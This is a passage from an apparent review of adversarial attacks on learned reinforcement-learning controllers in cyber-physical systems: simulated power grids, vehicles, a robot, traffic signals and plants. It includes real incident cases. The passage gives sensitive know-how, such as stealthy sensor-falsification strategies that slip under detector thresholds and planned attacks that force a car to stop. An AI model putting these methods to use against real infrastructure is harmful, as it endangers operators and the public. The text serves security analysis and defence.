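An attacker who can query a policy can estimate its gradients without a substitute model. The attacker raises one input value slightly, lowers it slightly, compares the two outputs, and repeats this for every input value. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to a policy that drove a simulated car from images of 84 by 84 pixels. At two queries per pixel, it needs 14,112 queries for each image. Because important pixels tend to lie close together, they also tried testing a random sample of pixels and then only the neighbours of those that mattered. This version did similar damage with between about 1,200 and 6,100 queries per image, depending on how long the search continued.

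Even the shorter search is too slow to repeat for every image while a car is moving. Xiao and colleagues therefore calculated one change from the first images of a drive and added it to all the later ones. This had nearly the same effect as the same method using the policy's true gradients. Random noise added in the same way was ineffective, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' results on games.

They also tested two kinds of substitute in the driving simulator: a policy that the attacker trained independently in the original environment, and a policy trained to imitate the victim's answers to queries. Attacks prepared on the imitation did more damage than those prepared on the independently trained policy, as did attacks that measured gradients directly. However, the imitation learned from the Q-values that the victim assigned to each possible action, and a deployed controller does not need to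 send those values to anyone.

Industrial controllers often have far fewer inputs than a camera image has pixels, so the plain method would need only 20 queries for ten sensor readings. On a running plant, however, the state would change between queries, so the estimate would describe the policy's response to a state that had already passed.

Queries can also help an attacker find physical conditions under which a policy fails. Xiao and colleagues changed the friction and bumps of a simulated road, or the masses of a simulated robot's parts, by up to 10 percent, and searched for settings that led to a chosen failure state. For a hopping robot, a search that learned from each trial ended 0.0017 units from that state, compared with 1.89 for random trials. For a car, the difference was small, at 22.75 compared with 25.02. They consider such attacks the most realistic of those they studied, because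 changing a road surface requires no access to software. But to find the right change, an attacker must run the policy repeatedly under altered physics, which for a real vehicle would normally require a simulator and a copy of the policy.

### Disconnecting lines on a simulated grid

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked controllers from the Learning to Run a Power Network competition. (This is a different Pan from the one whose team recovered floor plans from a robot's actions.) Every five minutes of simulated time, each controller receives the grid's layout, generation, demand and line flows, and can then reconnect lines at the substations or change the output of generators. A run on the main test grid, which had 36 substations and 59 lines, lasted at most 864 steps (three days) and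 ended early if the grid blacked out.

The attacker also saw the full state of the grid. Every 50 steps, or about four hours, it could disconnect one line from a permitted set of about a sixth of the grid's lines. Pan and colleagues left out lines whose disconnection would have caused an immediate blackout. They trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the controller's loss as its reward.

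In their white-box test, the attacker practised against the controller that it would later attack, although it only had to run that controller and never computed its gradients. In their black-box test, it practised against a different controller on the same grid. The table shows how many steps each controller survived, taking the lowest of three evaluations:

| Attacker practised against | KAIST controller | NANYANG controller | D3QN controller |
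|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

KAIST won one of the 2020 competitions, NANYANG came third in it, and D3QN is a simple baseline. The attacker trained against KAIST cut NANYANG's survival from 451 steps to 98, or from about 38 hours to 8. It did more harm than the attacker trained against NANYANG itself. The attacker trained against D3QN transferred poorly to the two better controllers. D3QN often fails without any attack, so an attacker training against it probably has little reason to find the power lines that matter. Pan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who trains against a strong controller learns which lines are critical to the grid, and those lines are the same for every controller.

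In a separate test, random disconnections also cut KAIST's survival sharply, from 738 steps to 55, while an attacker trained against KAIST cut it to 35. For PARL, another competition winner, survival fell from 864 steps to 104 with random disconnections and to 7 with the trained attacker. The transfer test did not include random disconnections, so it can't show how much of the fall from 451 to 98 steps came from the attacker's training. The attacker trained on D3QN did poorly, but that doesn't answer the question, because it may have settled on lines whose loss does little harm, whereas random choices would sometimes hit a critical one.

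Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding a controller's code or training algorithm is not enough to protect it. But their attacker could practise on an exact simulation of the grid and open lines at will. Anyone who could open lines on a real grid would be a serious threat whether a human or any other controller ran it.

They also tried adversarial training, in which a controller trains while under attack. They took the KAIST controller and trained it further against a fixed attacker:

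| Further training against | Steps with no attack | Steps under random disconnections | Steps under the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random disconnections | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| The trained attacker | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training the controller against the trained attacker extended the time it kept the grid running under that attacker's attacks from about 4 hours to 28, and also improved its performance without an attack. Training against random disconnections gave no protection against the trained attacker. Even with the best version of the controller, the grid blacked out well before the three days were over. Pan and colleagues did not report testing the retrained controller against a new attacker trained against it, which might have found new weaknesses.

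### An attack built from twenty safe recordings

Fan and colleagues assumed an attacker who never queries the target and has no description of the safety limits. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe operation, including observations and actions, and an environment for the same task that supplies the task reward. In the simulated vehicle tasks, the recordings total 6,000 steps.

The attacker builds three models, the first of which scores how dangerous a state looks. The attacker trains its own controller in the environment and trains a network to distinguish the states this controller reaches from those in the safe recordings. In the tank, the recorded levels would stay close to 1.0 m while the attacker's controller might reach 0.7 or 1.3 m, so the network would give a high score to levels far from 1.0 m without being given the height of the rim. The score measures how much a state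 differs from the recordings, which may not match the real safety limit.

The learner itself becomes the second model, the substitute policy. The third is a plant model, trained on the recordings, which predicts the next observation from the present one and an action. At each step the attacker looks for the false change δ, within the budget, that maximises

ĉ( f̂( o, π̂(o + δ) ) ).

Here o is the true observation. The substitute policy π̂ maps the false observation to an action, the plant model f̂ predicts the result of taking that action when the true observation is o, and the danger score ĉ rates that result. These three models supply the factors C, B and A from the tank example, respectively.

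Training the substitute took 12,000 steps in the environment, which is few for reinforcement learning. On a plant that acts every 180 seconds, however, that many steps would take 25 days of visible trial and error.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated car and drone tasks and one driving simulator, with three budgets for each. In 12 of the 15 combinations, it caused a higher safety cost than random noise, the only other attack in the main comparison with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own critics. In one drone task, at the largest budget, the safety cost rose from zero to 256 violating steps in an episode of at most 300.

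Noise did better in the other three combinations, which were one car task (CarRun) at the smallest budget and one drone task (DroneRun) at the two smaller budgets. Results at a budget of 0.10 suggest why. The table gives the mean safety cost per episode, from 50 episodes in the last column and 20 in the others:

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Attack through the victim's weights | Attack through the substitute |
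|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 100.7 | 96.8 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 267.1 | 65.6 |

The last two columns differ mainly in whose policy the attacker used to calculate the false observations. On CarCircle, the attack was almost as effective without the victim's weights. On DroneRun, the same kind of danger score was very effective with the victim's weights, but with the substitute policy the attack lost three quarters of its effect and became less effective than noise. The substitute policy was probably the cause of this drop.

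The danger score itself also contributed to the attack's effect. When Fan and colleagues scrambled the labels it learned from, the safety cost fell on all four tasks; on CarCircle, for example, it fell from 100.7 to 52.8. They also replaced the danger score with simpler scores that measured only the distance from the recordings. The original did better in 9 of 12 combinations, and the three exceptions were again those in which noise had done better.

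The count of 12 out of 15 depends partly on the choice of budgets. For DroneCircle, Fan and colleagues report the range of budgets over which the total safety cost kept rising. At larger budgets, 94 percent of episodes ended early, which left the drone less time to accumulate violations, so the total fell even though violations per step kept increasing.

### Recordings of a different controller

In the main experiments, the 20 recordings came from the controller under attack. Fan and colleagues also tried recordings of other controllers that had learned the same task independently, in 33 combinations of controllers and budgets. The median safety cost was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own recordings, so the source generally made little difference.

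The attack outperformed random noise of the same size in 25 of the 33 combinations when it used another controller's recordings, but in only 19 when it used the target's own. The second result is a much lower rate than 12 out of 15, and it comes from a wider set of controllers. Most of the evidence that the attack outperforms noise therefore depends on which controllers the experimenters chose.

The choice of recordings sometimes made a large difference. On CarRun, the safe recordings of certain controllers produced no usable danger score, and the attacks based on them failed. Attacks based on another controller's recordings raised the safety cost from 4.9 to 102.4 in one case and from 0.0 to 129.8 in another. An attacker whose first attempt fails could therefore try different recordings, but would have to find out that the attempt had failed, and an attempt on a real plant might alert the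 operator.

These results weaken the case for protecting a controller by keeping its own logs secret. Developers publish recordings of safe behaviour so that others can train safe controllers, and an attacker could use the same files. However, Fan and colleagues used only recordings from the same task with the same physics. They did not test whether recordings from one vehicle help against a vehicle with different dynamics. An outsider attacking a one-off industrial plant would have to rely on recordings from systems that behave differently.

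### The robot experiment

Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track. Its policy received 130 numbers: 128 that summarised the camera image, plus the measured speed and rate of turn. A run lasted up to 300 steps and ended if the robot left the track. The cost is the share of steps in which the robot broke a limit on speed or turning, or which it never drove because it had already left the track. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 0.1:

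| Attack | Runs that left the track | Mean cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0 |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0 |
| Largest change of action, through the substitute | 4 of 10 | 34.7 |
| Highest danger score, through the substitute | 17 of 19 | 65.2 |
| Largest change of action, through the robot's weights | 5 of 5 | 83.9 |
| Highest danger score, through the robot's weights | 5 of 5 | 81.9 |

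Both objectives worked equally well when the attacks were prepared with the robot's own weights. When they were prepared on the substitute, the cost caused by the attack that only tried to change the action fell by 49 percentage points, while the cost caused by the attack that aimed for danger fell by 17, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the tank example. An attack that aims only to change the action depends entirely on C, which varies between policies, whereas one that aims for danger also uses the physics and hazards that all the policies share.

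Five runs is a small sample for the noise baseline. Even if noise drove the robot off the track in a third of all runs, five clean runs in a row would occur about one time in eight. Nine more runs with noise twice as large also produced no exits, which makes the comparison more convincing. The experiment covers only one robot and one track over two days, and Fan and colleagues did not alternate the attacks within a session. They did compare their attack with the other substitute-based attacks within four sessions, and its cost was higher each time.

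The attack relied on the compromised perception pipeline described earlier, and one workstation ran both the policy and the attack. The experiment therefore shows that the attack works on physical hardware, but not that an outsider could carry it out by placing objects in front of the camera.

### Two related attacks on learned controllers

Jiang, Liu and Kong's *Vulnerability analysis for safe reinforcement learning in cyber-physical systems* (2024) also studies attacks meant to cause safety violations, but according to Fan and colleagues it assumes an attacker with more access, who has the policy's gradients and a formal statement of the safety rules. This makes it a white-box attack. Jiang, Liu and Kong also co-authored Fan's paper, so the two papers are best read as successive steps by one group.

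In Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma's *Robust deep reinforcement learning against adversarial behavior manipulation* (2026), the attacker wants the victim to adopt a particular behaviour. It has demonstrations of that behaviour and learns which false observations produce it. Fan and colleagues list this attack as needing no gradients, critics or safety rules. However, the victim must take part while the attacker is training, which Fan and colleagues' own attack does not require. On a real plant, this would mean many trial attacks on the running controller, unless the attacker had a private copy.

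Fan and colleagues' comparison slightly favors their own method. They count any run of the victim's policy as a query, so they list Behzadan and Hsu's copying attack as needing queries. But Behzadan and Hsu's attacker recorded normal operation without choosing the inputs, and Fan's attacker relied on the same kind of recordings in the main experiments.

### Hardened controllers and spoiled recordings

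Fan and colleagues tested their attack against six controllers that other researchers had trained to resist false observations. Three had trained under attack or with random noise. The other three had trained with a penalty for changing their actions sharply when the observation changed slightly. The table gives the mean safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10:

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
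|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Under attacks that raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Under attacks that raise safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| With a penalty (version "kl") | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| With a penalty (version "klmc") | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| With a penalty (version "klmr") | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

Training under attack or with noise protected the CarCircle controllers well against random noise, reducing the safety cost from 48 to at most 15. It protected them much less against the calculated attack, and on DroneRun the controllers trained this way did worse than the ordinary one.

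The penalty worked better because it reduces C, the response of the action to the observation. For the "klmc" controller on CarCircle, even an attacker who had the controller's weights reached a safety cost of only 7.5. But a controller that responds less to its observations can be worse at its task. On DroneRun, the reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded one controller because it earned almost no reward. They tested only one trained controller for each combination of method and task, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

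They also tried spoiling the recordings before the attacker received them, by adding noise or mixing in episodes of random behaviour. On DroneCircle this reduced the attack's safety cost in 14 of 15 combinations. It also made the recordings much less useful to honest users, whose imitations earned at most 387 points instead of 740. On CarCircle the effect was small, sometimes reducing the safety cost and sometimes increasing it. On DroneRun, some of the spoiled recordings made the attack up to 25 times as damaging as clean ones.

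A wider safety margin also helped, and it reduced reward less. In the CarRun task, some controllers had learned to drive more slowly and earned 7 to 15 percent less reward than the standard one. At attack budgets up to 0.10, they committed no violations, even when the attacker used their weights. At 0.20, their safety cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard controller.

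## The argument that decisions are exposed when the model is secret

An operator can encrypt a policy's weights, but the policy still has to act. Its pump speeds, valve positions and green lights change the plant, and people outside the control room may see those changes or help to cause the next ones. The argument that a secret model leaves a controller exposed starts from this fact and has four premises:

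1. An attacker can observe the controller's actions or their physical effects.
2. The attacker can influence some of the controller's inputs or surroundings.
3. The attacker can predict the controller's responses well enough without the model.
4. Prediction lets the attacker do more harm, or hide it better, than the same influence used blindly.

According to this argument, keeping the model secret therefore does not remove the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can learn from a system or influence it.

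This conclusion does not need all four premises. If an attacker can do harm by using their influence blindly, the attack surface exists even if they cannot observe or predict what the policy does. Observation and prediction matter for the stronger claim that an attacker can exploit the particular way a policy makes its decisions. Several common objections weaken only this stronger claim, and some even support the weaker one.

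### Public streets and closed plants

Nobody disputes that an attacker can observe a traffic signal controller, because anyone at the junction can see the lights. Saleh and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that a roadside attacker knows the whole combination of lights the controller has chosen. They do not claim that a driver could work out the combination from one light alone.

The premise is false for an outsider, who can see neither the readings nor the commands of a distillation column behind a fence. It becomes true for anyone who gets onto the plant's internal network, and many industrial networks are easier to reach than their operators intend. Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that the security firm Censys found more than 5,200 controllers from a single manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, that were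 reachable from the internet, about three quarters of them in the United States.

Some intruders are also collecting the kind of information that prediction requires. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, found several groups mapping control loops inside the plants they have entered and copying configuration files and alarm data. ("OT", operational technology, means the computers that run machinery.) Intruders usually get in through office computers. TechTarget's *News brief* cites the vendor TXOne Networks, which traced 96 percent of industrial incidents in 2025 to a compromise of ordinary IT systems.

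Dragos, Censys and TXOne all sell security products or services, and their figures cover all kinds of industrial controllers, presumably very few of which run a learned policy. The figures still show that a fence and an internal network are weak reasons to assume that nobody is observing a controller.

### Influence without machine learning

An intruder who can write any value to a sensor line does not need to predict anything, as the frozen level reading in the water tank showed. Critics of adversarial machine learning have raised the same objection about image classifiers for years.

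Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the common scenario in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. They noted that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise, works in any light and always makes the model miss the sign. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind. In most of the scenarios that researchers had used as motivation, Gilmer and colleagues thought an attacker with a given goal would not choose a calculated perturbation over a method that involves no machine learning.

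If an intruder can wreck a plant by freezing one sensor reading, calculated attacks on its controller become less interesting. Encrypting the model's weights does not prevent the simpler attack, so an operator cannot rely on secrecy. Predicting the controller's decisions helps the intruder only when something limits what the intruder can change, and the realism of an experiment therefore depends on whether its limits would exist outside the laboratory.

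Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to give at least one convincing real example for each set of attacker restrictions they study. Well over fifty papers on defending classifiers had assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system that required the change to be undetectable. Saleh's restrictions meet this standard because a roadside transmitter cannot delete real vehicles or edit the reports from other roads. The budget of 0.1 in Fan and colleagues' robot experiment is harder to justify, because an intruder who can already rewrite the robot's inputs has no obvious reason to stop at 0.1.

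Experiments may limit the attacker to small changes because operators and alarms watch the readings, but the size of a change is a poor measure of what an operator would notice. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an input that nobody can tell from the original from one that merely looks unsuspicious. Altered plant readings usually need only look unsuspicious, because the operator sees the reading but not the true value. In the tank, a reading 30 cm too low looked perfect once the level had settled, but an experiment that limited the attacker to 10 cm would exclude this attack. A second level sensor would make the attack easier to notice, since the operator could compare the two readings.

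### How accurate the prediction has to be

The attacks on substitute models described earlier took a lot of work to prepare. Pan and colleagues' attacker practised on an exact simulation of the power grid, and Fan and colleagues' attacker had an environment for the robot's task. For a one-off chemical plant, engineers may need months to build a good simulator, and even the careful one in Darmstadt inaccurately predicted how the learned controller would perform. An attacker who needs an accurate copy of such a controller will often fail to get one.

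How much accuracy an attacker needs depends on the choices open to them. The attacker in the traffic experiment trained an imitation of the controller on two simulated episodes of normal traffic. Having seen only its own approach, the imitation chose the same lights as the real controller 79 percent of the time. With the reports from all four approaches, it was right 99 percent of the time. Saleh and colleagues then attacked the controller through each imitation:

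| What the attacker could see | Agreement with the controller | Mean wait, 10 false vehicles per lane (s) | Mean wait, 20 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approaches | 99% | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Own approach only | 79% | 15.4 | 27.2 |

The much poorer copy was about as useful. Saleh and colleagues call the two attacks comparable, although a formal test with a margin of 2 seconds did not establish that they were equivalent. The result is limited evidence about predicting a controller in general, because this attacker could only add vehicles and the copy's other errors hardly mattered.

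Designers of conventional controllers face the same problem, so it may not be caused by learning. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) assumes that the attacker knows the whole model of a conventional control system, which it calls a conservative assumption. It notes that an attacker could acquire this knowledge by watching the system's communications for long enough. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) tests an attack on laboratory hardware.

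That attack depends on knowing the controller's internal state, the numbers it carries over from one step to the next. An eavesdropper who starts listening late does not know them. Suppose a controller keeps half of its previous internal value at each step and adds something calculated from the new reading. An eavesdropper who applies the same rule to a first guess that is off by 10 cm will be off by 5 cm after one step and by about 0.1 mm after ten. If the controller keeps a running sum of all past errors, as a PID controller does, the mistake in the first guess never shrinks.

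The experiment compared two standard designs that differ in this way. With LQG, the attacker could estimate the internal state exponentially fast and complete every stage of the attack without setting off the detector. With LQI, which includes a running sum, the attacker's estimate was imperfect and the detector caught the attack in its later stages. However, the 2021 paper warns that if an attacker obtained the exact state in some other way, the hidden damage could be much greater with LQI than with LQG.

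Attackers can therefore predict the decisions of other kinds of controllers, as well as neural networks, without stealing the model. Gilmer and colleagues make the corresponding point about classifiers, noting that people can also fool hand-written rules and human judges. They think learned functions still deserve separate study because these may fail in ways that neither past experience nor ordinary testing reveals. The same applies to learned controllers, because engineers may never test the sensor reading at which a network fails.

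### What prediction adds

At the Cologne junction, an attacker who always reported the maximum number of false vehicles did at least as much harm as one who had trained an imitation of the model. If this held everywhere, the argument would be wrong to assume that prediction increases the harm. Secrecy would still be irrelevant, but for a different reason, since the attacker would have no use for the model.

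The experiment does not quite prove this. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a strictly more capable attacker does worse than a weaker one. They treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, because the stronger attacker could always have copied the weaker. Here, an attacker with an imitation could also have followed the simple rule of reporting the maximum every time. Saleh's attacker instead searched for reports that would change the controller's choice of lights, which is not the same as making people wait, and it falsified only 77 percent of the steps. An attacker who used the imitation to predict waiting times might have done better than the simple rule or arrived at the same rule.

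In the same study, a selective attack had almost no effect because it interfered too rarely. The attacker used the imitation to predict when the controller was close to changing its choice and interfered only at those moments, about 4 percent of steps. The mean wait was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.3 without an attack.

Saleh and colleagues argue that an imitation still lets an attacker choose between disrupting everyone and shortening their own wait. Their comparison did not test this claim well, because it used the imitation for disruption. The shortest wait on the attacker's own approach, 1.1 seconds, came from random false reports. The wait was 1.7 seconds with the imitation and 2.1 seconds with the maximum reports.

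The evidence for the premise is stronger where the best way to attack is not obvious in advance. An attacker choosing among power lines or altering a mixture of 130 inputs has no simple rule to follow, such as "always report the maximum". On Pan's power grid, an attacker trained against the controller itself did more damage than random disconnections. In most of Fan's simulated tests, an attack prepared on a substitute did more damage than random noise.

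Prediction can also help an attacker hide, as the laboratory comparison of LQG and LQI suggests. *Cyber Physical Attacks with Control Objectives* (2016) simulated a remotely controlled helicopter that an LQG controller tried to hold steady. The attacker calculated signals that pushed the helicopter to chosen velocities without noticeably raising the statistic that the alarm monitored. When the attacker put more weight on reaching those velocities exactly, the statistic rose. An attacker who knows less can still trade precision for stealth, but more crudely and without knowing how close the statistic is to triggering the alarm.

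A plant's physical inertia especially hinders blind attackers. If each falsified reading shifts a tank's level by 1 mm, up or down at random, and the controller makes no corrections, the level is typically about 10 mm from where it started after 100 steps, because most of the shifts cancel out. If all 100 shifts go the same way, the level moves 100 mm. Inertia therefore protects a plant well against noise but poorly against a steady push, which requires an attacker to know only the sign of the effect.

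Interlocks, the devices that shut down or override equipment at fixed limits, are a stronger reply because they work whatever the policy does. But an attacker who wants to stop production can drive the plant to the point where the interlock trips, and some interlocks run on computers that attackers can try to reach. Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, reports that a US government warning about Siemens controllers covers the F-series, which is made for safety functions. The warning does not mean that anyone has disabled one. A mechanical relief valve is not connected to a network, and predicting the policy helps an attacker only to keep the pressure below the valve's setting.

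### An attack planned over decisions

A controller often consists of several learned components, and fooling one may not achieve the attacker's goal. Choi, Alfeld and Ma's *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint from November 2026, describes how an attacker who knows the system's modes of operation but little about its learned models could plan for this.

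Their example is a simplified self-driving car with six modes: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants the car to reach a target mode, for instance "stopped", as soon as possible, and has three kinds of information:

- the complete map of modes and the actions that lead from one to another;
- P(a | s), an estimate of how likely the car is to take action a in mode s if nobody interferes;
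- α(s, a†), the probability that an attempt to force action a† in mode s succeeds.

The attacker needs no weights or gradients during planning. Everything about the learned models is compressed into the success probabilities α.

When an attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The probability of moving from mode s to mode s′ is therefore

T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†) · [1 if a† leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α(s, a†)) · (total P(a | s) of all actions a that lead to s′).

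This gives the attacker a Markov decision process in which the car's modes are the states and the attempts are the actions. The reward is 1 in the target mode and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor makes arriving earlier worth more. Standard methods then calculate the best attempt for each mode, and Choi and colleagues call the result an attack policy. Although the attacker is solving a reinforcement-learning problem, the car's own software need not have learned its decisions by reinforcement.

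A smaller model of a car, with invented numbers, shows what the planning achieves. When the car is lane keeping, it continues with probability 0.8, decelerates with probability 0.1 and starts to park with probability 0.1. When it is decelerating or parking, it stops with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to lane keeping. The attacker's attempts to force any of these actions succeed half the time when the car is lane keeping or decelerating, but only one time in ten when it is parking.

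Suppose the attacker tries to make the car decelerate and then stop. The chance that it decelerates is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the chance that it then stops is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. The car may also start parking of its own accord, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and then stop with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The chance of a stop within two steps is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.28, or about 34 percent. The same arithmetic for other strategies gives:

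| Strategy | Stopped within two steps | Average steps until the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4% | 30.0 |
| Force an action chosen at random in each mode | 13% | 11.4 |
| Aim for parking, then stopping | 18% | 8.7 |
| Aim for decelerating, then stopping | 34% | 4.7 |

All three attackers have the same power over the models, but the planner stops the car more than twice as fast as the attacker who chooses at random, so prediction adds harm in this example. The planner's probability estimates can all be wrong, because the two routes are otherwise alike and the planner only needs to know that a stop is easier to force from decelerating than from parking.

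If the attacker could force a stop from parking eight times in ten instead of one, aiming for parking would become the better plan, with 49 percent stopped within two steps against 37. Nothing about lane keeping has changed, yet the best attack during lane keeping is different. Choi and colleagues stress this property, since it means that an engineer cannot judge the danger to one component by testing that component alone. (Their text has the attacker favour the route whose final step has the smaller α. Their own formula implies the larger, so this is presumably a slip.)

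They also describe how the car's tuning could defeat a simple plan. A cautious car slows down when it detects an obstacle, so one false obstacle leads it towards a stop. A car tuned to keep moving drives around the obstacle, so the attacker needs a more elaborate deception. Someone who had watched the car in traffic would know which kind it was. The same observer could also see whether it was slowing or passing, which the attacker must know if the plan assigns an attack to each mode.

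The analysis also makes other generous assumptions, namely that the attacker knows the map of modes perfectly and that someone can supply the values of α. Measuring those values would take experiments on the car's models or good substitutes, so the attacker may still face the difficulty of obtaining the model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also leaves out failed attempts that cause a third action, and they describe the paper as preliminary work in progress. It presents three configurations of the example car in the accompanying software and reports no field test. It therefore shows how an attacker could plan with little knowledge of the models but leaves open how well the plan would work on a road.

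### Attackers who guess

The most cited criticism of such research on practical grounds is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). They argue that people who attack working machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that this is why security practitioners have given little priority to defences against adversarial examples.

In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or computing gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a learned detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and those the team examined more closely used tricks known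 for decades.

A public contest in 2021 had a similar result. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their own expertise in phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries, which is researchers' standard measure of how much effort an attack takes, did not include the time people had spent thinking.

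Other papers have reached compatible conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. It gave three kinds of reasons to doubt the risk: the attack would not serve a real attacker's goals, ordinary security measures would largely prevent it, or academics had carried it out without malice. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients. It considers the most practical attacks to be blind changes, made without querying the model or knowing anything about it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although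 in practice it is part of a larger system.

These criticisms count heavily against the claim that attackers will soon be training substitute policies for chemical plants, but they support the weaker conclusion, because if real attackers guess, withholding the gradients deprives them of something they would not have used. Secrecy may still have some value. Apruzzese and colleagues see merit in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They also qualify the claim in their title. Near the end of the slides, they return to whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they cannot prove it yet.

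### The incident record

Cyberattacks with physical consequences are rare. The vendor Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. The best accounts of recent cases are in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). It draws on a review by the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, which covered about forty incidents from the second quarter of 2026. The table includes some of these incidents, the earlier Stuxnet attack as summarised in TechTarget's news brief, and a later case from Bosch's *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (2026).

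| Case | What the attackers reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fast16, components from 2005 | Engineering simulation software | Silently wrong results in selected calculations |
| Stuxnet, used from 2009 | Uranium enrichment at Natanz, Iran | Destroyed centrifuges |
| Monterrey water utility, 2025–26 | Office network and an industrial gateway | No access beyond the gateway |
| Campaign against US controllers, from March 2026 | Controllers in government, water and energy facilities | Stolen project files, false operator displays, some disruption |
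| Israeli food producer, 2026 | Refrigeration valves and the central controller | Destroyed compressors; most of a week spent rebuilding |
| ZionSiphon, 2026 | Nothing: the malware deleted itself through a coding error | None |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Refrigeration at about 700 shops | Disrupted refrigeration |

The attackers who did physical damage understood the process. Whoever struck the food producer knew which valve positions would destroy a compressor, whereas the makers of ZionSiphon, which targeted water treatment, had left its damaging functions unfinished. Help Net Security concludes that attackers have lacked this kind of engineering knowledge, not access to the controllers. They needed to predict how the plant would respond, but they did not have to go through a learned policy to move the valves.

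That knowledge may be getting easier to get. In Monterrey, the intruder was looking for data to steal and learned about the industrial gateway and its importance from a commercial language model. The attempt to get through the gateway failed because the utility's passwords were good. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to explore Siemens controllers (NSA, 2026). According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, this was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

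Fast16 is the closest precedent for an attack on a learned controller. It altered the results of simulations that engineers trusted, only in calculations relevant to nuclear weapons and high explosives, and never touched machinery. A developer who trains a policy in a simulator depends on such software in the same way, so fast16 is a real counterpart to the attack that Xu and colleagues studied, in which altered physics teaches a policy the wrong behaviour. However, the attackers behind fast16 targeted the engineers' conclusions, and nobody has reported its use against a controller in training.

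None of these accounts describes an attack that exploited a deployed reinforcement-learning policy, and no other documented case has come to light. This is weak evidence that such policies are safe, because so few are deployed. Suppose that one plant in a thousand had a learned controller, which is probably a large overestimate, and that attackers chose their targets at random. At 57 attacks a year, they would strike such a plant about once in 17 years, and even then they might ignore the policy and manipulate the valves directly. An attack that did work through the policy could also go unrecorded, because the logs would show a controller responding normally to its readings, and an investigator might blame the damage on a faulty sensor.

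## Whether such attacks can be detected

Whether an attack is stealthy depends on the detector. To say how stealthy an attack is, a researcher has to specify which data the detector receives, what it calculates from them, how large the result must be to raise an alarm, how many false alarms the operator will tolerate, and how long the detector has to decide. If any of these changes, a previously undetected attack may be detected.

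### Stealth and small changes

Whether an attack is detected depends on more than its perturbation budget, because a detector can catch a small change and miss a larger one made gradually. Suppose a detector on the water tank predicts each level reading from the previous reading and the pump speed, and raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong by more than 2 cm. An attacker who suddenly lowers the reading by 3 cm sets off the alarm. An attacker who lowers it by a further 1 cm at every step does not, because each new reading is only 1 cm from its prediction. After 30 steps, the reading is 30 cm too low.

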